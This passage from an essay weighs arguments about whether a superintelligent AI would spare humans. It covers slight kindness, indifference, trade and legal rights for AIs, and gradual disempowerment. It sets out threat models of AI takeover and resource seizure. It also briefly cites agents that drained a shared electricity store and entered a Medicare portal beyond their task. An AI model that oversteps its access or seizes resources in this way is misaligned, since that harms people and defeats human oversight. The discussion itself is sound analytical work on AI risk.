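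Greenblatt answers that he means another kind of care, in which an agent will spend a billionth of its resources on people however rich it becomes. The farm owner with logarithmic values cared for horses in this way. Greenblatt notes that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth for an extra galaxy. His critics reply that this is a peculiarity of human minds, and that nobody should expect it in a superintelligence. Neither side has much evidence, because nobody has ever faced such a choice.

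Soares raised a different objection with Christiano, that an AI might well care a little about something like people but might then replace them with something it liked better. Similarly, people who wanted to preserve nature might still redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals, and the resulting animals might be very unlike today's.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, develops this objection. It describes an AI that picks up a preference for "free people getting what they want" and spends a billionth of the universe on it. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might enforce the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares do not predict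 any of these outcomes, but use them to argue that people would welcome an AI's care only if it took a very particular form, and that the AI's other preferences would probably distort even a promising form of care.

Christiano objects that ordinary kindness is less fragile than this. Someone who tries to help a creature and sees that it hates the help will usually stop and try something else. He thinks people care a little about cows getting what the cows want, not just about having attractive cows to look at. An AI with the same habit would not need a perfect theory of human welfare to see that people do not want to be killed or remade.

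This is a good reply to the more extreme examples, because people can tell an AI what they dislike, and they would object to nearly everything on the list. It is weaker where people would welcome each change but hate the eventual result, as might happen if an AI gave a teenager the power to make a foolish decision permanent. Soares pressed this point, but also said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep people and alter them rather than simply kill them. Many people would consider some of those alterations as bad as death, so Greenblatt counts a drastic change to someone's mind without their consent as a death in his estimates.

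### Whether kindness to the weak is a fluke

Christiano's main evidence that an AI might care about people is that people care about weaker creatures. He argues that humans spend well over a millionth of their resources on protecting such creatures, although evolution was not aimed at producing this. The one intelligent species we can judge from is somewhat kind, so it seems overconfident to be 90% sure that an AI would be less than a trillionth as kind as it could be.

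*Human Values Are Contingent*, another page of the book's supplement, explains human kindness as an accident. Early humans had to predict one another, and the easiest way for a brain to predict a similar brain was to imagine being in its place. This is why people wince when a stranger drops a rock on his toe. Gradient descent cannot use this shortcut, because an AI does not start with a human-like brain or body. Culture also contributed to human kindness. According to the supplement, the Christian belief that all souls are equal before God helped end most slavery, and other species probably would not have had a similar history.

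Christiano thinks such lists of causes support the opposite conclusion. Humans might just have been lucky if kindness needed a single rare condition, but if ten separate things each made people a little kinder, another kind of mind would probably have some sources of kindness too, though perhaps not the same ten. AI systems learn from the writing of people who are often kind, and their makers reward them for being helpful. Christiano accepts that AI differs in one way, because developers keep training it as it becomes more capable, whereas evolution shaped human kindness before people were clever enough to reason their way around it. An AI whose kindness often lowered its score in training would eventually lose that kindness.

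How people treat animals supports both sides. People pay to protect cows, but they pay far more to eat them. Christiano's own explanation is that people kill cows when it meaningfully helps them with something else, but not for arbitrarily small reasons. Slight kindness therefore helps the weak only when the strong have little to gain by harming them. The evidence from human behavior is reassuring only if a superintelligence would give up as little by sparing people as he thinks.

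### An agent that does not care either way

Suppose that an AI is indifferent to people. It takes what they need if

B + D > K,

where B is what it gains by using their resources, D is the value of removing any danger they pose, and K is what the taking costs it. People's welfare does not appear anywhere in the sum.

The AI is harmless while K is larger than the other two combined. Matthew Barnett, replying to Yudkowsky's essay, argues that K would be substantial because people fight hard when they learn that someone means to kill them for their atoms. Laws and institutions also exist to prevent such killing, and an AI that did it would look untrustworthy to everyone else, including other AIs. K is high in 2026, but it shrinks as an AI gains power over the people and institutions that impose it.

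Abundant resources in space would delay the harm to people, but the AI would still have a reason to cause it. For example, an AI might have ten robots, each able to collect 10 units of energy a day in the asteroid belt or 2 on Earth. It would send all ten to the asteroids and leave Earth alone. Once it had built more robots than it could use there, it would send the rest to Earth, because 2 units are better than none.

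An agent that wanted only a limited amount, such as a paperclip maker satisfied with a million paperclips, could stop there, and how it felt about people wouldn't matter. Yudkowsky replies that a company whose AI settled down in the woods with a small solar panel would call it a failure and build another. In a passage of their book that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI with many preferences will probably have at least one that is never fully satisfied. If each of n preferences independently has a 1% chance of being like that, the chance that at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for a hundred preferences and 95% for three hundred.

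Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, accepts much of this in a 2025 review of the book but disputes the conclusion. He argues that an AI may not have hundreds of unrelated preferences. Even if one preference makes taking over the world attractive, others may count against it, such as a reluctance to deceive people or a fear of failing. Carlsmith thinks the book assumes that taking over would have practically no downside for an AI, so that the slightest ambition would be enough to motivate it. That may be true of an overwhelmingly powerful AI, but it is a poor assumption about the less powerful ones that would have to come first.

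Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further and argues that language models have no drive to preserve themselves or compete for resources. Living things have such drives because they die without a constant supply of energy, and natural selection removed those that did not seek it. A language model produces outputs for people, and its goals come from their prompts.

This is a sensible warning against assuming that an AI wants what an animal wants, but it does not show that an AI needs an animal's drives to take what others need. The agents that drained the shared electricity store were following an instruction to keep their supply running, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal was trying to answer someone else's question. An AI that used up a river to finish a job for its user would do the same damage as one that wanted the water for itself.

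Indifference is therefore an unreliable basis for predicting what an AI will do, even if the indifference never changes. The players in Gathering were peaceful or violent depending on the supply of apples. Indifference also covers only a narrow range of preferences when the AI would give up little by sparing people, since even a slight preference for or against sparing them would then outweigh what it would gain from their resources.

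Yudkowsky would answer that giving people no weight isn't a narrow outcome, because an agent gives no weight to most of the things it could spend money on. Arnault would run out of money before he had spent $77 on each of three billion things. But people would not be just another of those things to an AI, because they made it, wrote much of what it learned from, and would have dealt with it from the start. Christiano sees this as a reason to expect the AI to have some attitude towards people, although it need not be a friendly one.

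An agent could also leave people alone without caring how their lives went, if it respected what belonged to them. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), named after an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips, Carlsmith describes law-abiding people who fill their own garages with paperclips. Their neighbours may think this wastes metal, but in a liberal society they have no right to break in and put the metal to better use. Carlsmith contrasts these people with an agent that cares only about how matter is arranged. Even if such an agent wants to fill the universe with happiness, it has a reason to replace existing people with something that produces happiness more efficiently.

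A rule of this sort might be easier to give an AI than the right kind of love. In his review, Carlsmith compares such a rule to a filter, which an action either passes or fails, so the rule is less likely to be stretched into something strange than a goal the AI tries to maximize. But a rule works only in the cases it covers. An AI that would never enter a farm without permission might still put a solar collector between the farm and the sun, since nobody owns sunlight in space. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy problem, in which an agent that cannot use one harmful method adopts a similar one that the rule does not mention.

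### Trade, contracts and rights for AI

If people cannot rely on an AI's kindness, they might still be able to trade with it. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, the more productive country needs 26 hours to make its own and the other needs 50. If the first makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, it needs only 25 hours and the other needs only 45.

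The calculation compares trading only with not trading. It leaves out the option of taking the other country's land, which may be worth more than anything its inhabitants can make on it. When tractors arrived, the work of farm horses became worth less than the resources used to keep them. Soares expects an AI to stop trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

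That leaves a period, perhaps a long one, in which AI systems are powerful enough to be dangerous but not powerful enough to take what they like. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes making AIs very averse to risk, paying them for their work and building institutions that let people make credible contracts with them.

Risk aversion would reduce the resources people need to give an AI to keep it peaceful. Suppose an AI has an even chance of seizing 100 units of resources and will get nothing if it fails. If it cares only about the average result, it will want at least 50 units to stay peaceful. If it instead values n units at √n, so that each extra unit matters less than the last, the gamble is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 to it, the same as a guaranteed 25 units. But if its chance of success rises to 90%, the gamble is worth 9, and people have to give it 81 units.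 People therefore still need to keep the AI's chance of success low.

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed giving AI systems legal rights to own property, make contracts and sue, much as companies can. Their argument is based on people's safety and does not require AIs to be conscious. Without such rights, they argue, people and misaligned AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. Rights would let the two sides trade repeatedly, so an attack would end a valuable trading relationship.

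Suppose trade with people is worth 1 unit a year to an AI, and it values each year's trade at nine-tenths of the previous year's. Continued trade is then worth 10 units, so the AI will not give it up for an attack that would gain it 5. But if it learns to make most of what people sell, and trade falls to 0.3 units a year, continued trade is worth only 3 and the AI gains more by attacking. The argument is therefore strongest while AIs still need people. It may hold for longer if AIs rely on legal property rights in dealing with one another, because they would then have a reason not to weaken those rights.

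How far that protects people depends on whether AIs could keep the law among themselves while excluding everyone else from it. Commenters under Soares's post disagreed about this, and one pointed out that colonial powers constantly fought each other and still took other people's land. Sutherland tenants kept their farms for a while if they had leases that a court would enforce, but that court belonged to a state that landlords also needed and couldn't just ignore. A contract between people and AIs would need an enforcer that neither side could easily replace.

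Rights would also let AIs own land and energy and compete for more. That could remove one reason for them to attack people while giving them a lawful way to acquire what people need.

### Losing out without an attack

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future even if no AI tried to seize it. In their view, economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Firms need workers, who then have money to spend, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. Wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI systems did nearly all the work, people would receive and spend a much smaller share of that output.

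No one would have to plan this. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose customers to one that let faster AI systems decide. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Those companies could also use their wealth to influence the law and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making each AI system do what its owner wants would not solve the problem.

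They describe two degrees of loss. In the milder case, people remain rich, perhaps because they own shares or receive a public income, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the more severe case, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities.

People could reach the second even while their incomes rose. Suppose the economy grows twenty-fold while people's share of income falls from 60% to 6%. Their income doubles, from 0.6 to 1.2 times the size of the original economy. But if the supply of land is fixed, and people and AIs spend the same proportion of their incomes on it, the share of land people can afford also falls from 60% to 6%. The eighteen families on the Strathy estate lost their land to a higher bidder in much the same way.

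The step from the milder loss to the severe one is the more doubtful part of the argument. People who own shares in a booming economy could outbid an AI for food, and a government could reserve farmland for them. A very small tax on a vastly larger economy would also feed everyone. But somebody has to impose that tax, and that may depend on people having political influence. Crofters, for example, won security of tenure only after many of them had gained the vote. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of influence gradually, while output is still growing and before most of them have any reason to feel poor.

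An AI could outbid a family for a field without breaking a law or wishing anyone harm. It might even be obeying an owner who would regret the result. Its conduct is hard to call hostile, since it pays the landowner's asking price and takes nothing by force, but it is not benign divergence either if the family goes hungry. Knowing whether the AI is friendly would help the family less than knowing who owns the field, what they could offer for it, and whether anyone could still make the landowner keep it for them.
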